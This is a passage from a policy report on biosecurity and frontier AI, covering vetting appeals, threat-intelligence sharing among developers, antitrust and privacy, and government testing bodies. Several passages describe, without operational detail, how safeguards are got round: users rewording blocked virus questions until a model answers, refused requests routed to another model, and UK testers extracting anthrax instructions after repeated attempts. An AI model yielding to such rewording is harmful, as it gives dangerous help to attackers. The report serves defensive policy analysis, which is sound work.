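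Refused applicants also need a reason for the decision and a second reviewer. OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* tells applicants that it receives too many proposals to give detailed feedback on the unsuccessful ones. Detailed reasons could also show a dishonest applicant what to change. A broad category, such as "identity not confirmed" or "research outside the programme", would reveal much less and still show an honest laboratory what to fix.

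Appeals could also let in dangerous users. In the earlier example, vetting refused about 500 honest applicants and let through one dangerous one. If appeals reversed 80% of the wrongful refusals, only about 100 honest people would remain shut out. But if one of the nine dangerous applicants who had been refused also won an appeal, the number of dangerous users would rise from one to two. The second reviewer would therefore need better evidence than the first had, such as a call to the applicant's institution, not just a more generous standard.

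Outside auditors could examine a confidential sample of approvals and refusals for unexplained differences between similar applicants. They should pay particular attention to applicants that compete with the company. They could also test whether the safeguards are running, which might have exposed Anthropic's 11-month gap sooner. They could report how often they disagreed with the company's decisions without publishing anyone's research plans.

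Companies could also share the vetting, so that a laboratory proves its identity once instead of separately to each company. This would save small laboratories a good deal of paperwork and make it harder for a refused applicant to try the next company. But a shared mistake would follow an honest applicant everywhere. Suppose each of three companies wrongly refuses 5% of honest applicants and wrongly accepts 10% of dangerous ones, and that their mistakes are independent:

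| | Three separate decisions | One shared decision |
|---|---|---|
| Honest applicant shut out by all three | 0.0125% (0.05³) | 5% |
| Dangerous applicant accepted by at least one | 27% (1 − 0.9³) | 10% |

The companies' mistakes would overlap in practice, because they would look at much of the same evidence, so the true differences would be smaller. A sensible compromise would be for the companies to share checks on facts, such as whether a person works at a particular laboratory, and each decide separately what that person may do with its models. The organisations that Carter and Butchello studied, which included national laboratories and small developers, had found few resources to help them assess risks or manage access. A shared checking service could help them too, if they could afford to join.

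## Sharing threat intelligence among developers

Shared checks on applicants do nothing about people whom a company approves and later bans. A banned user can open an account with a competitor the same day, and in Anthropic's chikungunya case, when Claude refused requests, a service sent them to another company's model. Since March 2025, six leading developers have had an agreement, run by the Frontier Model Forum, to exchange threat intelligence, which is information about who is trying to misuse a system and how they behave. The agreement is better suited to dealing with attacks on AI models than with scientists whose projects are worrying. Outsiders can't yet tell how much it has achieved.

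### What the agreement covers

The six companies are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Sharing is voluntary and stays among members, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. It covers three kinds of information:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws in a model or its safeguards. One example is a jailbreak, a repeatable way of getting a model to give help it should refuse.
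- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. Members may share information about who might be behind them.
- Capabilities of concern are things a model can do that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone develop a biological weapon.

A member that receives such information may use it only for safety and security. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a brief from May 2026, lists nine permitted uses:

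1. detecting threats and profiling the people behind them
2. developing models more safely, for example with training data that fills a known safety gap
3. preparing plans for incidents
4. testing models for dangerous abilities and weaknesses
5. improving safeguards against known attacks
6. safety research
7. writing internal safety policies
8. improving systems that detect misuse or unauthorised access
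9. finding and fixing weaknesses in the company's own systems

These limits give trade secrets some protection. A company that learns how a rival's classifier failed may use that information to fix its own, but not to build a better product for drug companies. The line between these uses is sometimes unclear, because a safer model is also easier to sell.

The Forum says its legal and technical arrangements also ensure compliance with antitrust law, which forbids competitors from colluding. But a contract between companies can't stop a customer or a government from suing, and a court could still decide that an exchange of information broke the law.

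### What the Forum says it has achieved

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared all three kinds of information, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop material on dual-use prompts in biology and hacking, such as guidance on what models should answer and datasets for testing them.

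This work could affect more biologists than warnings about individual users would. SecureBio's tests showed large differences in what models refuse. Companies that compared their rules might block more of the dangerous questions and fewer of the harmless ones. The Forum said in February that it aimed to tell the public more about the material later in the year.

The May brief says that sharing has led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies. Neither document says how many warnings members sent, how many concerned biology, or whether any stopped anyone. Neither describes a case or mentions an outside check. The Future of Life Institute had called the details of implementation and use unclear in November 2025, and the two updates address only a small part of that complaint. Some secrecy makes sense because describing a jailbreak can help others use it, but yearly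 totals would reveal very little.

The best outside evidence that members use the agreement concerns distillation. In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect it. But Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* quotes Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, who later told Congress that members had taken "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even when discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it. If members were that cautious about a practice that costs all of them money, they may well have been at least as cautious about sharing information on a suspicious biologist.

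The Frontier Model Forum's newest shared tool covers only hacking. *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* rates a jailbreak by how much ability it unlocks, how wide a range of tasks it works for, and how easy it is to use and discover. The Forum is taking public comments until 21 December 2026. A biological version would be harder to produce because biological advice takes much longer to check.

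### Sharing, reporting and responding

The Forum's brief distinguishes information sharing from two other activities that people often confuse with it:

| | When it happens | Direction | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | Continuously | Among companies, researchers and governments | Learning and prevention |
| Incident reporting | After a defined event, within a set time | Usually from a company to an authority | Oversight |
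| Incident response | As soon as someone identifies an incident | Depends on the case | Containing the damage and recovering |

A company responds when it closes a dangerous account, shares when it warns its competitors, and reports when it sends an authority a formal notice of a qualifying event. The Frontier Model Forum told a US government workshop in May that it takes no part in mandatory reporting.

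The Forum worries that companies will share less if warning a competitor can trigger a legal duty to report. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, give this worry some support. They reviewed reporting systems in nine American industries and found that few try both to learn from incidents and to hold people accountable, because the two goals usually call for opposite designs. People who expect a fine have good reason not to report incidents. Wei and Heim suggest a separate system for each goal.

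The distinction also suits the Forum's members, who would rather not have regulators reading their exchanges. The Forum wants companies to share near misses and early warning signs through voluntary channels, and almost everything companies have published on biology so far falls into those two categories. If mandatory reports cover only clear incidents, governments will hear about the rest only when a company decides to tell them.

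### An invented example

Suppose company A, a member of the Forum, bans an account on Monday. The user had claimed to work for a small laboratory, spent weeks asking about a dangerous virus, and reworded blocked requests until the model answered one. On Tuesday, the same person opens an account with company B, another member.

| What A knows | Category | What B may do with it |
|---|---|---|
| The wording that got past A's classifier | Vulnerability | Test its own model and repair its safeguards |
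| The account's e-mail, payment and network details | Threat, because the user tried to manipulate the model | Search its own accounts for the same person |
| That A's model gave expert-level help | Capability of concern | Test its own model for the same ability |
| The user's unpublished research plans | None that clearly fits | Probably nothing, because A should not send them |

The account details fit only because the user attacked the safeguards. If A's classifier had let the questions through, as Anthropic's mostly did with the toxin researcher, A would have nothing that clearly meets the Forum's published definition of a threat, even though a biosecurity specialist might find the user just as worrying. The third category doesn't help, because it describes what models can do rather than what people are doing with them. Companies can still warn each other outside the agreement, and Anthropic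 shared its chikungunya findings with the AI companies affected.

B then has to find the person. Suppose B has 10 million accounts and A sends a network detail that one honest account in 100,000 shares. B will get about 100 false matches along with the right one. If A adds a second, unrelated detail that one honest account in 1,000 shares, the expected number of false matches falls to 0.1 (100 ÷ 1,000). A match on both details is therefore much stronger evidence that B has found the same user, but it isn't evidence that the user meant any harm.

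The nine uses don't include closing a customer's account, but B may monitor and investigate the account, then act under its own rules if it finds a problem. The Forum's public descriptions include no deadline for A to send a warning and no requirement to send one. If A takes two weeks to write up the warning, the user can keep using B's model in the meantime.

Many others never hear about the user:

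- Developers outside the Forum get no warning. Just Security notes that SpaceXAI is not a member and that no start-ups or smaller companies are. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) says that members must show they can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, which rules out most small companies.
- DeepSeek, Moonshot and the other Chinese developers of open-weight models are outside too. A warning would do little about copies that people have already downloaded, and the same goes for any Forum member that publishes weights.
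- DNA synthesis companies are not part of the agreement, though the user may need to buy from one. A seller may see a slightly odd order from a small laboratory and know nothing about the ban.
- Health agencies hear only if A chooses to tell a government and that government passes the warning on.

The Forum plans to extend sharing to other frontier AI companies first and is exploring how to share with governments. It doesn't name DNA sellers in its published plans, but they would be a better early addition than another AI company because they can stop a project when it becomes physical.

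### What older schemes suggest

Other industries have shared warnings for decades, and cybersecurity is the closest precedent. Companies in the same sector exchange signs of attack through sharing centres, including one for the health sector. In 2014, the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) found that some companies hesitated to share with competitors because their lawyers had warned them about antitrust law. The agencies said publicly that antitrust law should not hinder such sharing. In December 2015, Congress passed a law protecting it.

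Just Security argues that the law may have changed little about what was legal but made companies far more certain of it. Its writers had developed a similar proposal for AI and advised the sponsors of the current bill, so they have a stake in that reading. The 2014 finding is good evidence that legal doubt slows sharing, but it doesn't show that more sharing led to fewer break-ins. Threats are also easier to identify in cybersecurity, since a program is usually recognisable as malicious, while a question about a virus may come from someone developing a vaccine.

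Aviation shows why it matters who receives the information. NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, runs the best-known American scheme for confidential safety reports. It removes names before sharing the lessons, and pilots who promptly report an honest mistake can usually avoid a penalty. Wei and Heim report that the Federal Aviation Administration has at least eight more voluntary programmes for different groups of workers. They also cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft are reported to the agency's systems. Most of those reports came from one central system, and the rest came from at least ten others.

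Including DNA sellers and health agencies in threat sharing could help, because they may notice things that AI developers miss. But aviation safety reporting is only a partial model for this, because it protects pilots who report their own mistakes, whereas an AI company reports a customer who has not agreed to the arrangement and gets no protection.

Banks are closer to the AI companies in this respect. American banks must report suspicious transactions to the government without telling the customers involved, and the law protects the banks from being sued by those customers. A separate law lets banks warn one another about suspected money laundering or terrorist financing. But a bank can be fined for missing a criminal and loses little by reporting an innocent person, so banks file millions of reports a year, and investigators can follow up only some of them. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole*,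 Meserole (2026) advised Congress to put "signal rather than volume" first, apparently with the same problem in mind for AI.

The closest parallel in biology is the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members sell synthetic DNA. In 2009 they agreed to screen orders and customers by a common standard even though no law required it, which is an argument for voluntary schemes. But the standard, like the Forum's agreement, binds only companies that join, and those that stay out avoid the cost of screening.

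### Antitrust and other legal risks

When rival developers share warnings, it can look like collusion. Felstead (2025) lists information sharing, limits on output and dividing up a market as possible antitrust problems with cooperation between frontier labs. In the invented example, if A and B agreed not to serve a certain laboratory, the laboratory might call it a boycott. Company lawyers have had less to rely on since late 2024, when the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines for collaboration between competitors. Official opinions on a specific plan often take months, according to Just Security.

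The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill introduced in July 2026, would give companies a defence in court for exchanging information in good faith about listed AI security risks. These include a model that substantially helps someone develop a biological weapon. A company would have to prove that exchanging such information was its exclusive purpose, with no more than "an insubstantial part" of its action serving any other. A company that received information would also need internal controls on how its staff used it. Boycotts and price-fixing would remain illegal.

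Under this bill, A could tell B about the account with much less legal risk. The two companies probably could not promise in advance to refuse each other's banned users. That restriction is good because it would leave B to look at the evidence for itself.

A second, far more controversial part of the bill would let companies jointly delay or limit their models if they first notified the Justice Department. In September, Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reported a suit claiming that such coordination may have harmed paying subscribers. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both safety rules and antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*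 reported that the Trump administration later dismissed the exemption request as "moat-digging", or shutting out competitors.

Antitrust specialists are wary too. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a group of them in November about agreements to slow AI releases. Most opposed an exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. Just Security argues against relying on guidance alone because it would not bind private plaintiffs or override state law. The September suit shows that companies do face this kind of claim.

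Nearly all of this opposition is about slowing AI down, which has little to do with telling a competitor about a banned account. Congress could pass the information-sharing part separately, with the 2015 law as a model, and that part would be much harder to abuse. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had already secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill at one stage this year.

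Developers may also be citing antitrust when they are reluctant to share for other reasons. Members have exchanged jailbreaks under existing law. The bill covers only antitrust, so a scientist could still sue over a false statement or a breach of privacy. Meserole also wants clearer guidance on export controls and on when information that companies give to the government could become public.

### Privacy and false accusations

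A warning about a user could identify a scientist or expose their unpublished work. One way to limit this risk is to share as little as possible. For warnings about distillation, CNAS has suggested sharing account details, network origins, patterns of behaviour and "hashed" prompts. Hashing turns text into a fixed-length string of characters. Identical texts produce identical strings, so another developer can check for a match without the sender revealing the text.

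Sharing hashed prompts should work better against distillation than against biological misuse. Someone copying a model may send the same prompts from thousands of accounts, but a biologist who rewords a question produces a completely different hash. Hashed e-mail addresses and card numbers still match until the user changes them. Hashing them gives limited privacy, though, because anyone with a list of addresses can hash each one and look for a match.

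False accusations are harder to prevent. Anthropic's investigators could not tell what the scientists in its five cases intended, even though some cases included weeks of messages. B would have only A's summary. If A describes someone as a "possible weapons researcher", B can't check the claim and may not want to take the risk. If A instead writes that the user reworded one blocked request eleven times, B knows what happened and can look for the same behaviour.

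Warnings could also expire after a few months unless A renews them, and A could be required to send a correction when it reverses a ban. The Forum mentions neither measure in its public descriptions, and doesn't say there whether banned users can find out that a warning exists. Telling every banned user would alert the dangerous ones, so an independent reviewer could instead check a sample of warnings and have the mistaken ones withdrawn.

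No published evidence shows how well any of these remedies works for AI companies. The banks' experience is still a reason to adopt them early, because companies file a great many careless reports when they are protected for reporting and nothing discourages carelessness.

### Spreading what the agreement is meant to contain

Biosecurity specialists use the term "information hazard" for information that is dangerous to share even with good intentions. A collection of jailbreaks for biology questions is an example, because it would help attackers as directly as it would help defenders test their models.

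Adding recipients makes the scheme more useful but also makes a leak more likely. If each recipient independently has a 2% chance (an invented figure) of leaking the collection in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is 11% with six recipients (1 − 0.98⁶) and 45% with thirty.

Developers should share different information with different recipients. A DNA seller needs to know that a developer closed a customer's account for suspicious behaviour, but not how the jailbreak worked. The Forum has proposed a similar scheme for the results of biological tests, with one tier for the public, one for trusted experts and one that stays private. It calls the scheme preliminary, and has published no evidence on whether companies follow it or whether it has prevented a leak.

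Caution can also delay sharing. The Forum's safety fund supported a project that produced about 1,000 prompts for testing whether models help with bacterial threats. At the end of 2025, the dataset had still not been reviewed for information hazards, so outside testers could not use it.

### Rivalry

The companies that are supposed to warn each other about threats also compete for the same customers. A company that reports a jailbreak admits that its safeguards failed and lets competitors benefit from its work, so each company has some reason to share less information than it receives.

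Developers' exchange of information on distillation shows that rivals will cooperate when the same opponent is hurting them all. Biological misuse gives them a weaker motive. When one developer bans a user who then moves to another, the first loses nothing more by staying silent and the second gains a subscriber, while the public bears the risk. Giving information only to members who contribute could reduce free-riding, but it might encourage them to send trivial warnings to meet a quota. It would also shut out DNA sellers and health agencies, which may have little to offer the AI companies.

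Another remedy is a neutral host. The Forum is a separate non-profit, but its members fund it and their executives sit on its board. It is also small, with operating revenue of $3 million in the 2025 financial year. Others have proposed alternatives. In July 2026, *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) argued for an "AI threat fusion center". Fusion centres, which already exist in American policing and counterterrorism, combine information from many organisations in one place. *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that an alliance linked to the chipmaker Nvidia announced plans for a Shared AI Findings Exchange in August 2026.

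Meserole told Congress that strengthening existing channels would be faster than building new institutions. He has a stake in this because he runs one of those channels, but he is probably right about speed, and several competing exchanges could each end up with only some of the information. The aviation example suggests that companies might trust a new, independent body more, since pilots report to an agency that neither employs nor punishes them. A fusion centre could include DNA sellers and health agencies from the start, but companies would tell it less if they thought regulators or the police could read everything they sent.

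## Government testing and joint laboratories

Governments have legal power over others, laboratories that may lawfully handle dangerous organisms, and intelligence on foreign weapons programmes. AI developers would lack all three even if they shared every warning they had. The United States and Britain already test AI models under voluntary agreements with the companies. In October 2026, Britain also announced a laboratory that will use AI to defend against disease. OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to two-thirds of its stated £300 million, in credits and services instead of cash.

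### What governments can add

If a test question touches on a foreign state's weapons work, only people with security clearance can write it or judge a model's answer. A company's own biologists might not realise that the answer matches something classified. But outsiders can't check how such a test is marked.

Governments also have laboratories, such as Porton Down, that could lawfully check a model's advice about a dangerous organism, though some experiments would be too risky to justify even there.

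The officials who test models usually don't have legal authority over them. In June 2026, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The department's own testing centre, CAISI, had apparently tested one of the models days earlier, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, but its findings seem to have had little influence on the decision. No one in the government or the companies is legally required to listen to CAISI.

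### Testing before release in the United States

CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. It already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains how the testing works. Developers give CAISI their models before release, often with safeguards reduced or removed so that refusals don't hide what the models can do. Specialists from other agencies can join the tests, in classified settings if necessary. Developers may then improve their models, but don't have to. CAISI can also test models after release. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased.

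CAISI relies on a group called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) for specialist knowledge. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the group's founding members in November 2024, including the Defense Department, the National Security Agency, the National Institutes of Health, and the Energy Department with ten of its national laboratories. More than ten agencies now take part. The group's subjects include chemical and biological security, nuclear security, hacking and conventional weapons.

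The Business Software Alliance, a software industry trade group, welcomed the May agreements and called CAISI the right place for this work, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*. Its support is unsurprising, since the agreements are voluntary and let each company decide whether to release a model.

A month later, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), that set up a second testing process under the NSA and other security agencies. It covers hacking and does not mention biology. Developers can choose to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The order says that nothing in it authorises compulsory licensing.

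Thirty days is enough time to run question sets and computer tasks many times, but not to run a laboratory trial like Active Site's, in which the participants' work alone took eight weeks. If the government copied this process for biology, it would still have to judge most new models by what they write.

### What the public learns

NIST does not break down the 40 evaluations by company or subject, so outsiders can't tell how many involved biology or what the results were. CAISI has been more open about Chinese models. It can download an open-weight model without anyone's permission and is not bound by an agreement with the developer. The public therefore knows how readily GLM-5.2 answers sensitive biology questions, but not what CAISI found in the unreleased American models.

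CAISI has since become less open about all of them. In May, the Commerce Department removed a section of its website describing the new agreements, without giving a reason, Transformer reports. In June, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. CAISI still published some reports at first. In July, it released its assessment of GLM-5.2 and a joint evaluation with UK AISI of another Chinese model's hacking ability.

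By November, CAISI had stopped publishing its research, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report on ABC News. It also had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and no permanent head. The White House had removed one director in April after four days, and the next resigned in July. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics fear officials could soften findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and attention.

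Members of Congress from both parties have objected to the secrecy. Republican Senator Budd wrote to the administration asking it to let CAISI publish where possible, because open findings help other researchers (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Democratic Congressman Ro Khanna wrote to the Commerce Secretary asking for a justification of the blocked reports and removed documents. Khanna's main concerns were Chinese propaganda and hacking (Khanna, 2026), and neither letter mentions biology.

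The rules of the newer testing process are also secret. Officials finished its voluntary framework in August but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later declined to give key documents to a non-profit that had sued for them, even though the two had reached an agreement in September.

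Testers have two good reasons to keep some biology results secret. Published questions can end up in a model's training data, which spoils the test, and a detailed account of what a model got right could help an attacker. Neither reason applies to basic facts, such as which models CAISI tested for biology, for how many days, with or without safeguards, and whether the developer fixed the weaknesses CAISI found. Companies already publish some of this. OpenAI's document on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that UK AISI discovered. Transformer notes that they list none from CAISI, which could mean CAISI found less, or only that its findings stayed private.

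### National laboratories as testers and customers

The Energy Department's laboratories have also worked with AI companies outside CAISI's agreements. OpenAI began working with Los Alamos in 2024 to study how a chatbot might affect practical laboratory work. The small Los Alamos pilot followed in 2025, but the best evidence on that question came from Active Site, a non-profit.

Since then, national laboratories have also started using the models. Lawrence Livermore, for example, uses GPT-Rosalind for defensive work through OpenAI's Rosalind Biodefense. This gives its scientists practical experience that should make them better testers. But a laboratory that depends on a company's model may be slower to report that the model is dangerous.

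The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) addresses a similar problem in the new hacking tests, where the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes adding outside assessors from government-funded research centres. These centres do not rely on money from AI developers because contracts with their government sponsors limit outside work. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

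This would be harder in biology. The centres it names specialise in computing and security, and the obvious biological equivalents are the national laboratories. OpenAI does not pay salaries for Livermore's defensive work, but it does give the laboratory something valuable. The government could still use such a laboratory as an assessor if different staff did the testing and the laboratory disclosed what it gets from each company.

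### The UK AI Security Institute

UK AISI, which opened in November 2023, has about eight times the budget of its American counterpart, CAISI, which gets $10 million a year, according to ABC News. Transformer also counts a temporary loan to CAISI and puts the ratio at almost six. Both estimates imply that Britain spends roughly $80 million to $90 million a year on UK AISI, although nearly all the companies whose models UK AISI tests are American.

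The institute has about 100 staff from technology companies, universities and the intelligence services. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, describes four of them trying to get an unnamed chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. The chatbot refused at first, but gave detailed instructions after repeated attempts. The institute reports such failures to the model's developer, which tries to repair its safeguards and tells the testers what it has changed. The institute says it has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested.

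The institute's results are much better evidence about safeguards than about the chance of an attack, because getting instructions out of a chatbot shows that its safeguards failed but not that the instructions would work.

UK AISI publishes some of its research but shares much of it only with certain companies and government agencies. It has no regulatory power, does not learn how companies train their leading models, and depends on those companies for early access. Anthropic gave it Mythos for testing in April 2026, making it the only government organisation outside the United States to get the model. The institute published its findings within six days of Anthropic's announcement, which shows how quickly a skilled public body can report on a model when the company cooperates. If a company refused, the institute could still test the public version, but it would not see what the model could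 do without safeguards.

### The UK AI Biosecurity Lab

On 24 October 2026, the British government announced the AI Biosecurity Lab. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) says the laboratory will first work on detecting biological threats earlier and developing vaccines and treatments faster. Its first tasks do not include testing AI models.

| Contributor | Stated value | What it will provide |
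|---|---|---|
| UK government | £100 million | Public funding |
| OpenAI | £100 million | Computing and model credits, and access to its most capable relevant models |
| Anthropic | Up to £100 million | Model credits, access to models, and technical support |
| Google DeepMind | No figure | Joint research, and possibly access to Gemini and scientific models |
| Basecamp Research | No figure | Access to its biological AI models, and expertise |

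The AI Biosecurity Lab will be an independent non-profit with a scientific advisory committee drawn from universities, industry and charities. It will work with the UK Health Security Agency, the Animal and Plant Health Agency and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which runs Porton Down. The government hopes that philanthropists will also contribute. The announcement does not specify who will appoint the board. Stan (2026), in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, points out that it also names no director, site or start date, and does not state how many years the £100 million has to last.

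Credits cannot pay staff or buy freezers, so the public money would have to cover both, and the number of years it must last matters. UK AISI pays its staff, apart from senior leaders, up to £145,000 a year. If the new laboratory hired 100 people at that rate, their salaries would cost £14.5 million a year. That would leave almost £19 million a year for buildings, equipment and experiments if the public money were spread over three years, but only £5.5 million a year if it were spread over five.

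The announcement's "up to £300 million" therefore overstates what the laboratory can freely spend. If it would otherwise have spent £30 million on AI models, for example, the credits free that £30 million for other uses. The remaining £170 million in credits pays for AI use that it would not have chosen to buy. Some of that use may be very useful, but it isn't equivalent to another £170 million of public money.

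The first tasks are still a sensible choice. Earlier detection and faster vaccines would help against any outbreak, whether natural, accidental or deliberate. This includes an attack by someone who used an open-weight model.

The laboratory will use the companies' models rather than assess how dangerous they are, which UK AISI already does for the government. 凤凰网's *英国拨款1亿英镑建AI生物安全实验室 OpenAI、Anthropic提供最高2亿英镑模型额度* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the same spending package includes another £120 million for UK AISI and £65 million to develop countermeasures against pathogens.

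### Relying on the companies' credits and access

The separation deals with the most obvious objection to the companies' support, that a public body might go easy on its donors. UK AISI, which is government-funded, would be responsible for finding out whether Anthropic's model was dangerous. The AI Biosecurity Lab could keep its credits without having to judge the companies that gave them.

But it will not avoid conflicts of interest completely. The laboratory will also help the British medicines regulator decide how to regulate medicines designed by AI, and both its main donors sell AI for drug research. Its scientists may honestly prefer rules that suit the models they use every day. The laboratory relies on Anthropic's credits, so it can't remove its conflict as easily as Ian Hogarth, an early investor in Anthropic who sold his stake when he joined UK AISI.

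Refusing the credits would not make the laboratory independent either. OpenAI and Anthropic limit who may use their strongest biology models, so even a well-funded public laboratory would need their permission or have to use weaker models. The difference may be small for analysing data, where open-weight models already score nearly as well as the best closed ones, but much larger for designing new treatments. Accepting the offer seems better because the laboratory could gain so much from the strongest models.

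The government could reduce the risk through the terms of the gift. The companies could commit the credits for a fixed number of years and agree not to withdraw them because of what the laboratory publishes. The laboratory could store its data and software in forms that work with any model, and regularly repeat some of its work on an open-weight model. The announcement describes only what each company will provide, so nobody outside the negotiations can tell whether the agreements include such terms.

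The US government could also cut off a British laboratory's access, even if Anthropic wanted to keep helping it, by again imposing export controls like those of June 2026. The Commerce Department has lifted those controls but, according to SecureBio, keeps the right to bring them back.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that trust can also break down over issues unrelated to biology. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any limits, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. In September 2026, a divided appeals court upheld that decision. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security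 risk. In August, another federal court had ruled that a parallel decision was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.

In biosecurity, that same influence allows a company to withdraw a dangerous capability or close an account. A government may see this power as a threat if it depends on the model, but may demand that companies use it if it is worried about misuse. The dispute does not seem to have stopped all technical cooperation, since CAISI kept testing models. But Transformer reports that the White House removed CAISI's director in April partly out of hostility towards Anthropic, where he had worked. People who can judge frontier models often come from the companies that build them, so excluding former employees would leave the government with fewer able testers.

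### Early warning for defenders

SecureBio argues that governments had early warning of Mythos's hacking ability only because Anthropic chose to give it. The company let selected businesses and agencies use the model before a wider release, which gave them time to find and fix weak systems. No law or standing arrangement required this. OpenAI's Rosalind Biodefense gives some defenders a similar advantage in biology, but it also depends on a company's decision.

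Choices like these become less reliable as more companies build capable models. If five developers each reach a dangerous capability, and each has an independent 90% chance of warning defenders first (an invented figure), the chance that all five do so is 59% (0.9⁵). A developer that gives no warning may be the one whose model causes harm.

SecureBio expects biological danger to appear gradually, as models help with more stages of the work, so governments would also find a dangerous advance harder to recognise in biology than in hacking. SecureBio makes three proposals for recognising such an advance and acting on it in time.

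The first proposal is for the US government to require an independent biological evaluation of any model it buys or uses. Developers that submitted to testing and addressed the risks it found would get some protection from lawsuits. No company would have to sell to the government, so an open-weight developer in China could ignore the requirement. The legal protection would also need strict conditions, since a company might otherwise choose an easy test to reduce its liability. SecureBio tests models and would probably gain work from such a rule, but independent testing is still a reasonable answer to companies evaluating their own models.

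Its second proposal is to standardise the tests so that scores are comparable across models, which would make a sudden improvement easier to spot. Standardisation would not show how much danger a higher score represents, because SecureBio's own index combines tests done on computers. Standard tests would therefore need occasional laboratory trials alongside them. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security has likewise urged the government to make CAISI prioritise biological risks.

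SecureBio also wants a national standard that withholds advanced biological capabilities from unverified users by default. This would replace the companies' separate access rules with one set. Scientists who were refused access would know which rule they had failed to meet, but, as with shared vetting, one mistake would affect their access to every company's models.

SecureBio accepts that none of this settles who decides that a model has become dangerous, or what happens next. In *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official*, Raj Panjabi (2026) argues that voluntary safeguards are not enough, and he wants governments to agree on clear triggers before a crisis. One trigger might give vaccine developers and DNA sellers access to a model 60 days before the public if two independent testers find that it doubles beginners' success in a laboratory.

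Such a rule would need an agency with the staff to run the tests and the authority to delay a release. CAISI has skilled staff but lacks the authority, which several bills in Congress would give to a federal regulator. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats* reports that fears about AI have led the administration to revive biosecurity work, years after it cut the departments responsible.

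## Legal duties and proposed laws

Frontier labs already have legal duties in the European Union and California, and will have more in New York and Illinois from January 2027. Most of these laws require a company to write a plan for handling catastrophic risks, follow that plan and report serious harm. None clearly requires a company to tell a government that a customer may be working on a biological weapon. Three bills in Congress would go further than the state laws, but none has passed.

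### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk", typically because they took a lot of computing to train or have very many users. Developers must test these models against hostile use, evaluate their risks and report serious incidents, according to *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a report from Harvard's Belfer Center. The European Commission counts lower barriers to chemical and biological weapons among the possible systemic risks, according to ASIS International's *EU Commission Releases Security Requirements for Advanced General-Purpose AI Providers*, which covered the release of the Commission's Code of Practice on how to comply.

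Signing the Code is voluntary, but the Commission also refers to it when judging what companies that refuse to sign do instead. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* adds that the Commission has promised signatories "increased trust" and will focus on checking that they follow the Code.

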